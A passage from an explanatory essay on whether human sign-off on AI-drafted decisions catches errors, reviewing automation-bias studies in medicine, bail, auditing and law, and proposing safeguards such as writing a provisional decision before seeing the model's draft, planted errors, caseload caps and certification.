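| 90% | 15 | 11 |

With 50 wrong drafts, the official must catch 19% of them to correct as many letters as they spoil. With 10, they must catch 99%, so almost any review adds errors overall. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the official spoils 1% of sound letters. An official who spoiled only one in a thousand would improve even the better model's output by catching 30% of its mistakes. The table also counts all errors equally, although wrongly refusing a disabled person is usually worse than wrongly paying someone.

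Rare errors may also be harder to catch. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Reading a letter is a different task, but an official who has just approved 99 sound drafts has a similar reason to expect the next one to be sound. A better model has probably also stopped making the obvious mistakes, so the remaining ones are more likely to look right.

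### Officials who follow advice they already agree with

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people defer to algorithms more than to human experts. In experiments published in 2023, they gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance along with other evidence that contradicted it. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants gave the algorithm's predictions no more weight than the expert's, so the experiments showed no sign of automation bias.

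In their second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that people often stereotype negatively. They call this selective adherence. They did not find it in a third experiment, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, but they ran that one soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials more alert to discrimination.

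Dutch police officers were similarly selective when they used a mock predictive policing system in *‘Just like I thought’*. They followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations did not change how much they trusted the system. Officers who reject advice only when it contradicts a hunch will catch some mistakes but miss those that fit their own prejudices.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment on discrimination in 2023. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers asked 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some decided alone, some had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had advice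 from an AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on their AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women, but those with the discriminatory AI favoured men. The AI's bias affected their choices even though they rejected a lot of accurate advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following its advice.

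This result is a little less damning because participants earned more when they picked applicants who performed well, and the discriminatory AI predicted performance slightly better than the fair one. But real employers and lenders have the same incentive, and in later interviews participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

### Judges and bail scores

The best evidence from real decisions comes from bail cases. Many American courts use the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring system that uses a defendant's age and criminal history to predict whether they will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation to release the defendant or demand cash bail.

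*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge saw the score in some of 1,891 cases, chosen at random. Researchers can't count a judge's mistakes directly, because nobody learns what a defendant would have done under the decision the judge did not make. But the random selection let them estimate whether seeing the score changed the error rate.

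Showing the judge the recommendation made no detectable difference. The judge disagreed with it in about 30% of cases without seeing it and about 25% after seeing it. The score alone would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and violent crime, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. This judge therefore corrected more mistakes than they introduced. Ben-Michael and colleagues found the same when they compared the judge with a language model of the time.

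In Utah, judges were harsher than the score recommended. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analysed 9,855 cases from four counties, where judges decided from the papers without a hearing. Judges demanded cash bail contrary to the score's recommendation in 52.7% of all cases when they decided without the score, and in 46.1% when they had it. Whether this was an improvement depends on how much harm one thinks cash bail does compared with the crimes it might prevent. The more weight Imai and colleagues gave to the harm of bail, the better the decisions with the score looked. An agency must therefore decide what counts as an error before it can tell whether its reviewers fix errors, and for bail that decision is partly a moral one.

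In a wider review, *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found few signs of blind trust in risk scores. They conclude that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that judges often override them. In Virginia, the influence of the recommendations fell over time.

Some judges make better decisions by overriding an algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 bail judges in which a minority did better than the algorithm. Both the better and the weaker judges had information that the algorithm lacked, but only the better judges knew which of it mattered. They paid attention to aggravating circumstances and violent charges, which the researchers found in the case reports. Weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with an address in another state, which predicted little.

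These results may overstate how well human review catches mistakes in reasons drafted by AI. Accepting a finished draft saves officials much more work than accepting a number, so they have more incentive to accept the draft.

The largest trial of a language model in court did not measure whether judges caught its errors. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. The first got an assistant called JudgeGPT and training specific to it, the second got JudgeGPT and general technology training, and the third got only the general training. Districts with more judges in the first group resolved more cases, about 6.3% more at the typical level of exposure, and appeals fell slightly.

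Appeals are a weak measure of missed errors, because the losing party must notice the mistake and be able to afford an appeal. But the training steered judges towards improving and summarising text and away from open-ended legal questions, which may explain why the tool did no visible harm. A judge who asks for a clearer version of a paragraph already knows what it should mean, so a mistake in the new version is easier to spot than an invented precedent.

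### Doctors shown wrong answers

Medical researchers have planted errors and counted how many people accept them, which the bail studies could not do. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

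| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column, effectively the rate at which radiologists caught the fake AI's mistakes, is the better-known result. The middle column matters too. Even very experienced radiologists gave a wrong rating about 18% of the time when the AI suggested the right one. At those rates, they would correct about five and a half of the 12 wrong suggestions and change about five of the 28 right ones to wrong ratings. Their final ratings would be barely more accurate than the AI's, and those of the inexperienced radiologists would be less accurate.

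This doesn't mean hospitals should stop radiologists from checking AI. An AI that is wrong 30% of the time is a poor guide to current products, and a rating one step too high may do little harm. The gap between experienced and inexperienced readers is probably more reliable than the exact figures. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with 20 trainee doctors, also found that those with more training were much less prone to automation bias.

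In the 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors diagnosed six fictional patients, according to NEJM Clinician. The doctors had recently completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered its weaknesses. They were free to consult ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, and to ignore its advice. About 70% consulted it. One group saw suggestions without errors, while the other saw some in which the researchers had planted serious mistakes. The second group's diagnostic scores were about 14 percentage points lower after adjustment.

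The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it can't show whether doctors would do better without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulation that also measured how 223 health professionals performed unaided. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made the professionals less accurate than they were on their own. An AI that is usually right can therefore improve the average result and still harm patients whose cases it gets wrong.

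According to the same review, giving clinicians the grounds for a recommendation does not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase their trust in a wrong recommendation. This gives reason to doubt that AI-drafted reasons will make errors easier to find, since a drafted refusal consists mostly of an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that fluent text makes automation bias worse, but reports finding no study that had tested this directly.

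Doctors can also reject advice that would have helped them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six cases, and half the doctors had GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it.

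### Skills that fade

Reviewers may also get worse at catching errors as they use the tool. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, notes that Budzyń and colleagues already saw this in a 2025 study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. The study covered only procedures that doctors performed without AI, before and after four Polish clinics introduced an AI system for spotting growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of these patients before the change and 22.4% afterwards.

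The study was a before-and-after comparison of 1,443 procedures, so a change in the clinics' patients or workload could explain part of the drop. It also covered only a few months on either side. Still, the doctors were experienced, the task was familiar, and the decline was large. If the catch rate of the official reviewing benefit letters fell in the same proportion, from 30% to about 24%, review would remove only two or three errors per thousand letters instead of five or six.

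Officials may be at greater risk of losing their skill than endoscopists, who still handle the instrument and look at the screen when they use AI. An official who stops writing refusals gets no practice at working out the grounds from a medical report, and new recruits may never learn how.

### Lawyers and auditors

There is much less controlled evidence about lawyers and auditors. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues had 127 law students complete legal assignments with OpenAI's o1-preview, with a legal research tool called Vincent AI, or without AI. Both tools made the students more productive, but those who used o1-preview handed in more hallucinated material than those who worked without AI. Students who used Vincent, which draws on real legal sources, handed in about as much as the group without AI. The students knew they were responsible for their work, yet some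 missed errors that a search would have exposed. Practising lawyers might do better, although the sanctions cases suggest that not all would.

Auditors in one experiment had the opposite problem. In *Man Versus Machine* (2022), Commerford and colleagues gave auditors the same evidence against a company's estimate, but told some that it came from their firm's AI system and others that it came from a human specialist. The auditors who were told it came from the AI proposed smaller corrections to the accounts. An auditor who proposes too small a correction to a £30 million warranty estimate leaves part of the company's mistake in place, even though the audit file may show a conscientious review.

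Neither experiment measured how often a professional catches a wrong argument in an otherwise accurate memo. Audit firms most need to know about this kind of error, since software can check citations and totals.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

The legal rules on meaningful human involvement mostly assume that a trained reviewer with enough authority will catch mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are largely unable to do the job these policies give them. He also argued that promising human review makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed tool, because the review reassures the public without correcting the flaw. The agency can then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

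Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works before relying on it. Walter (2023) argued similarly in a policy brief on the EU's AI Act that human monitors should be used only where evidence shows that they prevent harm.

The quality of the tool matters a great deal. Michigan's fraud software was wrong about 93% of the time. A reviewer who caught 30% of its mistakes would have cleared some 11,000 people and left about 26,000 falsely accused. No realistic catch rate would have made the system acceptable, though requiring a signature on each accusation might have made it look that way.

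The best reply is that review has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, connects human oversight with accountability and empathy as well as preventing bias. A claimant may need an official who can listen to an objection, reverse the decision and answer for it in court, even if that official seldom spots a mistake unprompted. Evidence on reviewers also takes years to collect, and removing them in the meantime would leave people with nobody to approach. In Wisconsin, removing them would also have made bail decisions worse.

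This is a good reason to keep a person in the process, and Green's proposal doesn't require removing one. But it doesn't justify an agency's using that person's involvement as proof that its letters are correct. An agency that makes that claim should know what share of errors its reviewers catch and how many sound drafts they make worse.

### When the machine is better than its reviewer

GPT-4 outperformed the doctors in Goh's 2024 trial, and much stronger models have since replaced it. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than medical AI alone. Something similar may be happening in law. In *Judge AI*, GPT-4o followed precedent more closely than federal judges did. The follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used GPT-5 to repeat a different experiment, in which judges had paid little attention to the law. GPT-5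 produced no typical hallucinations and made no logical errors in its legal reasoning.

If the standard is following the law, asking those judges to correct GPT-5's drafts would probably add mistakes. But both experiments used simulated cases with all the materials supplied, and a real judge also has to decide which witnesses to believe.

A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine can still improve its decisions by using information it lacked. The better bail judges used facts that the score didn't include. A benefits official could do the same by phoning a claimant and learning that they spend two days in bed after walking 200 metres, a fact that wasn't in the file and so wasn't available to any model. An official who only rereads the same medical report, with less skill than the model, has no such advantage.

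Reviewers can also notice when a model repeats a mistake. An official who sees the same misreading of a statute in six letters can report it, and the agency can then correct thousands of letters. But this works only if the official reads closely enough to recognise the mistake, and people have little reason to read closely when the model is almost always right.

On the adoption view, an official may still adopt a draft from a model that is better than the official at the task, but the official's approval is then little evidence that the result is right. The agency needs test results to establish that, as supporters of the tested-system view argue.

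## What would make sign-off more than a formality

Most rules on human review specify who the reviewer must be and what power they must have, but are much vaguer about how the reviewer should work. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, blame a habit they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers notice something that software does badly, add a person who does it well, and assume that the two will combine their strengths. But the person may delay every decision and still be too rushed to understand any of them.

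Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to decide first what role the person should serve, then regulate the person, the software and the workplace as one system. An official who hears claimants' objections needs time and authority. One who checks for errors needs evidence the software lacked and a way to learn which errors they missed. Regulators, courts and researchers have proposed several ways to meet these needs.

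### Deciding before the machine does

An official who reads the model's draft before deciding starts from the model's answer. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from March, suggests having reviewers make several decisions before they see the algorithm's, then comparing the two. The authority published the final version on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The Quebec courts' checklist for judges and the FRC's advice to auditors include similar steps. An agency could do this for every claim by having its system withhold the recommendation until the official has saved a provisional decision.

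Psychologists call this cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested it in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), using a simulated AI that gave advice about food. People who had to make an effort before using the advice, for example by choosing first, followed wrong advice less often than people who simply got the advice with an explanation. They still followed wrong advice too often, and they disliked the designs that helped them most. Choosing a low-carbohydrate ingredient is also very different from deciding a disability claim, so the results may not apply there.

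A provisional result can be a single word, so a stricter version requires the official to write the decisive reason as well, without help. Quebec's judges have advised one another to write the whole analysis themselves. A benefits agency could let the model write the background, the statutory text and the summary of the evidence, and have the official write only the paragraph that determines the result. This would take perhaps five or ten minutes, and is meant to stop officials from relying on a draft instead of thinking. The evidence that writing helps still comes mostly from judges' experience.

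The official should write that paragraph before opening the draft, because otherwise they can just paraphrase the draft. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants. Their choices became significantly less accurate when they saw a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. A refusal letter from a language model is also easy to understand, so it may mislead an official in the same way.

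### Time and caseload

Good design doesn't help an official who has only ninety seconds to check a system's output. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. The EDPS reports that many processed them without a proper review, partly because targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

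The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, recommends a maximum workload per shift, no other duties during reviews, and breaks for people who make distressing decisions. It gives no numbers. The Dutch authority thinks no single time limit would suit every decision, but suggests watching reviewers work through cases, with invented data if necessary, to learn how long they need.

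Officials can easily get around a minimum review time by leaving a file open without reading it. A maximum caseload is better because it removes the agency's reason to reward speed. American laboratories already have a cap for cervical smears. After newspapers reported in 1987 that overworked technicians were missing cancers, Congress tightened the law, and federal rules now let one person examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours. That allows just under five minutes a slide. The cap makes each result more expensive, and it doesn't ensure that technicians look carefully.

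### Override rates and planted errors

The EDPS recommends tracking how often reviewers override the software and reporting the figure to management. Publishing it would let outsiders notice a reviewer who never disagrees with the software. The figure is easy to collect but can be misleading. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafted letters are wrong. One official overrides exactly those 50, while another overrides 50 letters at random and fixes only two or three of the wrong ones. Both have an override rate of 5%, but the first sends out no wrong letters and the second sends out about 95, including the correct letters changed by mistake. A target for overrides would make the second official look diligent, so the rate is best treated as only a starting point, as the Dutch authority does.

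If officials record a provisional view before seeing the model's recommendation, the agency can better measure how often they defer to the model. If their provisional view differs from the recommendation on 15% of claims, but they reject the recommendation on only 2%, they are abandoning their own view in most disagreements. A senior official could decide a sample of those claims afresh to find out whether the officials' first view or the model's recommendation was right.

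An agency can directly measure how often officials catch errors by planting some. It slips a draft letter with a known mistake into an official's queue, records whether the official notices, and makes sure the letter never goes out. The Dutch authority calls this "mystery shopping", and the EDPS recommends it where it won't harm anyone or disrupt the reviewers' work. Airports use the same method, with software that adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags.

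The best evidence that planting errors helps reviewers comes from research on visual search. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards. Planted errors may therefore improve reviewing as well as measure it, if officials learn immediately what they missed. Nobody has shown that this works for mistakes in legal reasoning.

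The results are a poor measure of any one official. Someone who decides 1,300 claims a year, with an error planted in every fiftieth, gets only 26 tests. If they catch 13, their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%. An agency with 200 such officials would get 5,200 tests, enough to know its overall rate to within about two percentage points. The agency should use that overall rate to judge the system and be very reluctant to rank staff by their individual rates.

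### Someone to argue the claimant's side

For decisions with serious consequences, such as withdrawing funds, the EDPS recommends that two people review the case independently, with a fixed procedure for settling disagreements. The second review is meant to catch individual carelessness and prejudice, but it roughly doubles the cost. It is cheaper to review only a sample of cases twice, as American laboratory rules do by requiring a second qualified person to re-examine at least 10% of the smears the first person judged normal.

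A second reviewer who sees the first one's refusal may simply agree with it. One remedy is to tell the second reviewer to argue for approval, much as the Catholic Church long appointed a "devil's advocate" to argue against making someone a saint. The evidence that assigned opposition works is mixed. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that groups produced more and better solutions when a member really disagreed than when a member was assigned to disagree.

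Language models make a faster version possible. Since a model can argue well for either answer, the agency can have it write the best case for approval and require the official to reply. That takes a few minutes instead of an hour of a second official's time. But the case for approval may leave out whatever the model missed the first time, so it can't fully replace another person who reads the evidence.

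### Keeping the prompts and drafts

EPIC, an American privacy group, told the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) that the ICO's draft guidance on automated decisions leaves a loophole for organisations that have a person press a button after the software has decided. Under the draft, a button press should not count as meaningful human involvement. But somebody has to prove that the person did nothing more, and only the organisation has the records.

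The obvious remedy is to keep the prompt, the model's version and the first draft with each decision, and hand them over if the person affected challenges the decision. California requires part of this from the police. Under SB 524, in force since January 2026, an officer who uses AI to write a report must disclose its use and sign a statement that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The police must keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the report. Defence lawyers can then compare the draft with the final report, a comparison that inspectors of auditors' work often can't make.

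The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep those systems' automatic logs for at least six months, but not until December 2027. Six months is also too short, since the NEH plaintiffs needed longer to get the documents about ChatGPT.

For tribunals, Administrative Law Matters suggests in-house AI systems that watermark the text they generate, or computers that can't access generative AI. A watermark would show which paragraphs came from the model, although an official could retype them. Since 2024, British central government departments have also had to publish details, in a public register, of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public. The register listed more than 100 systems by November 2025, according to the ICO. A claimant can learn from it that a tool exists, but not whether an official used it on their claim.

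Records are cheap to store, but they can deter officials from correcting the software, even though they are meant to protect those officials. A Polish employment service told its advisers that the system would record any change they made to its classification of jobseekers. One adviser recalled a trainer warning them not to make corrections "because the Ministry will check it". Advisers rarely overrode the system. An agency can avoid discouraging corrections by requiring the same explanation from officials who agree with the software as from those who disagree. Officials who write their reasons before seeing the recommendation meet this requirement automatically.

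### Certifying under penalty

The law can require signers to state what they did, which a signature alone doesn't show. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify that they have reviewed each annual and quarterly report, that to their knowledge it contains no material misstatement, and that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have evaluated them. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the false certification was wilful.

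An agency could divide the certificate in the same way. The official would state which evidence they had read and declare that the decisive reason was their own. The agency head would certify each year that the agency had tested the model, measured how many errors its reviewers catch, and given them enough time. Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair, could not truthfully have certified that he knew why each grant had ended.

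The threat of prison is less effective than it sounds, because prosecutors must prove what the executive knew. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to their part in a huge accounting fraud, but Scrushy said his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. The duty to evaluate controls is probably more useful to copy than the criminal penalties, because it gives the person in charge a specific task, and someone who hasn't done it can't plead ignorance of the results.

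### Asking signers to explain

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has begun to test whether authors understand work they have signed. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee argues that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. Every paper for the 2027 conference therefore needs a video in which an author explains it.

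Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes and show the author. AI may help with the slides, but an author must give the talk. The video may not supply a missing proof or correct an error, so the paper must be complete and correct without it, just as an auditor's spoken explanation can't fill a gap in the audit file. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

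The committee calls the rule an experiment, and STOC will not announce its accepted papers until February 2027. STOC listed 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in either of the two previous years, despite the rule and a separate limit of five per author. Watching all the videos would take roughly 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members.

An author could rehearse an AI-written script for a video, and nobody can interrupt a video to ask a question. A short conversation is harder to fake. A supervisor could pick one in 50 signed refusals and, within a few days of the decision, ask the official which evidence mattered most and what would have changed the result. An official who can't answer probably didn't make the decision. A fluent speaker may still bluff. Even a careful official may forget the details, so the supervisor should let the official consult the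 medical report but not the model's draft.

### Which proposals already bind anyone

Few of these measures bind the officials who decide benefit claims. The nearest binding rules mostly cover other people:

| Proposal | Nearest binding rule |
|---|---|
| Provisional view first | Advice only |
| Decisive reason written unaided | Advice only, to Quebec's judges |
| Maximum caseload | American laboratories that read cervical smears |
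| Published override rates | Medicare Advantage insurers must publish the share of requests they approve after an appeal |
| Planted errors | Staff who read cervical smears must take yearly tests on slides with known diagnoses |
| Second reviewer | The same laboratories, for a sample; under the EU's AI Act, certain biometric identifications from December 2027 |
| Kept drafts | AI-written police reports in California |
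| Personal certification | Executives of companies listed in the US; lawyers in US federal courts; Californian police officers |
| Explaining the work | Authors who submit papers to STOC |

A regulator's advice can still matter. The Dutch Data Protection Authority referred to its guidance on human intervention when it asked the country's tax administration for a plan on automated risk selection.

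### The benefit refusal, done again

Suppose the agency combines these measures. As before, reading the file takes 40 minutes and writing a letter without AI takes another 80. The other times are guesses, and an agency would have to time its own staff.

| Step | Minutes | What the file shows |
|---|---|---|
| Read the claim and medical evidence while the system withholds the model's output | 40 | Which documents the official opened, and when |
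| Write a provisional result and the decisive reason | 8 | A dated note that nobody can edit later |
| Read the model's draft and check it against the evidence | 10 | The prompt, the model's version, the first draft and the official's changes |
| Answer the model's best case for approval | 5 | That case and the official's reply |
| Certify and sign | 1 | What the official read, and that the reason is their own |
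| Total | 64 | |

The agency also plants an error in one claim in 50, has a second official decide one in 20 from scratch, and questions the signer about one in 50. These checks add an average of about four minutes per claim, bringing the total to 68 minutes. An official could decide about six claims in a seven-hour day.

Suppose a benefit is available by statute only to people who cannot work 16 hours a week. The claimant says that walking 200 metres leaves them in bed for two days. The official reads the file and notes a provisional refusal, because the claimant completed a five-day work trial in February without missing a day. The model also drafts a refusal, but on the ground that the claimant can walk 200 metres. That ground ignores the claimant's argument, so the official replaces it with the work trial.

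The model's case for approval includes the point that the trial lasted only four hours a day. The official replies that five such days make 20 hours, which is above the limit. Both the trial and this reply go into the letter, because an internal note that the claimant never saw may not count in court.

If the claimant challenges the refusal, their lawyer gets the note, the prompt and both versions of the letter. The lawyer can see that an official reached the result before reading the model's draft, so an argument that software made the decision would probably fail. The claimant can still win, perhaps by showing that they spent the week after the trial in hospital. The official would then have to address a fact that undermines the stated ground. The original letter, which the official signed after ninety seconds, never mentioned the trial, so it gave the claimant no reason to bring up the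 hospital.

The new process can't force anyone to think. An official in a hurry could type "refuse, can walk" after a minute and then accept the draft, but the file would show how long the official took and what they typed.

### Cost, box-ticking and blame

At 68 minutes per claim, the agency saves 52 of the 120 minutes that a claim takes without AI. Using AI with only a ten-minute check of the draft saves 70, so the added safeguards use up about a quarter of the gain. An agency that planned on ninety-second signatures will find 68 minutes unworkable, because it expected each official to clear 280 claims a day. It would do better to admit that the software decides and meet the legal conditions for automated decisions.

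To save officials' time, the agency could let software approve claims where the law allows and give officials only the proposed refusals. But the officials would then know that the model had recommended refusing every claim in their queue, which defeats the purpose of hiding its recommendation. For a similar problem, the Dutch authority suggests adding random people whom the algorithm did not select. If the model proposed 600 approvals and 400 refusals, the agency could mix 200 of the approvals into the queue. Officials would spend about 680 hours on those 600 claims, compared with 2,000 hours to decide all 1,000 without AI.

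*How AI Can Learn From the Law* goes further, proposing to bring in human experts only on appeal. This is the cheapest way to give people a human judgment, but it helps only those who appeal, and few Medicare Advantage patients do. Someone too ill to work may be less able than most to appeal.

Officials will learn to produce whatever the agency records. After a few months, many provisional notes may consist of one stock sentence about insufficient medical evidence. The EDPS does not intend its checklist as a formal test of compliance, and the Dutch authority says its document isn't a checklist. The best response is to rely most on planted errors and live questions, since an official can't pass either by filling in a form. Even these become less effective over time. Staff warn each other about planted files, so the agency has to keep planting new errors, preferably ones that real reviewers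 have missed.

Certification could also worsen Elish's "moral crumple zone", because a junior official who has signed a declaration for every claim is easier to blame than the manager who set the caseload. The EDPS recommends investigating the causes of a failure instead of seeking a scapegoat, and letting reviewers halt the whole system without fear of reprisal if they suspect a wider fault. These policies are sensible, but a manager under pressure can ignore them.

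The certificates offer firmer protection if they follow Sarbanes-Oxley in giving the heavier duty to the head of the agency. The official would answer only for false statements about what they read and decided, while the head would answer for the caseload, the choice of model and the test results. If a manager then gave the official 30 claims a day instead of six, the official could refuse to certify the ones they had not read, and the agency would have no valid signature for those letters.
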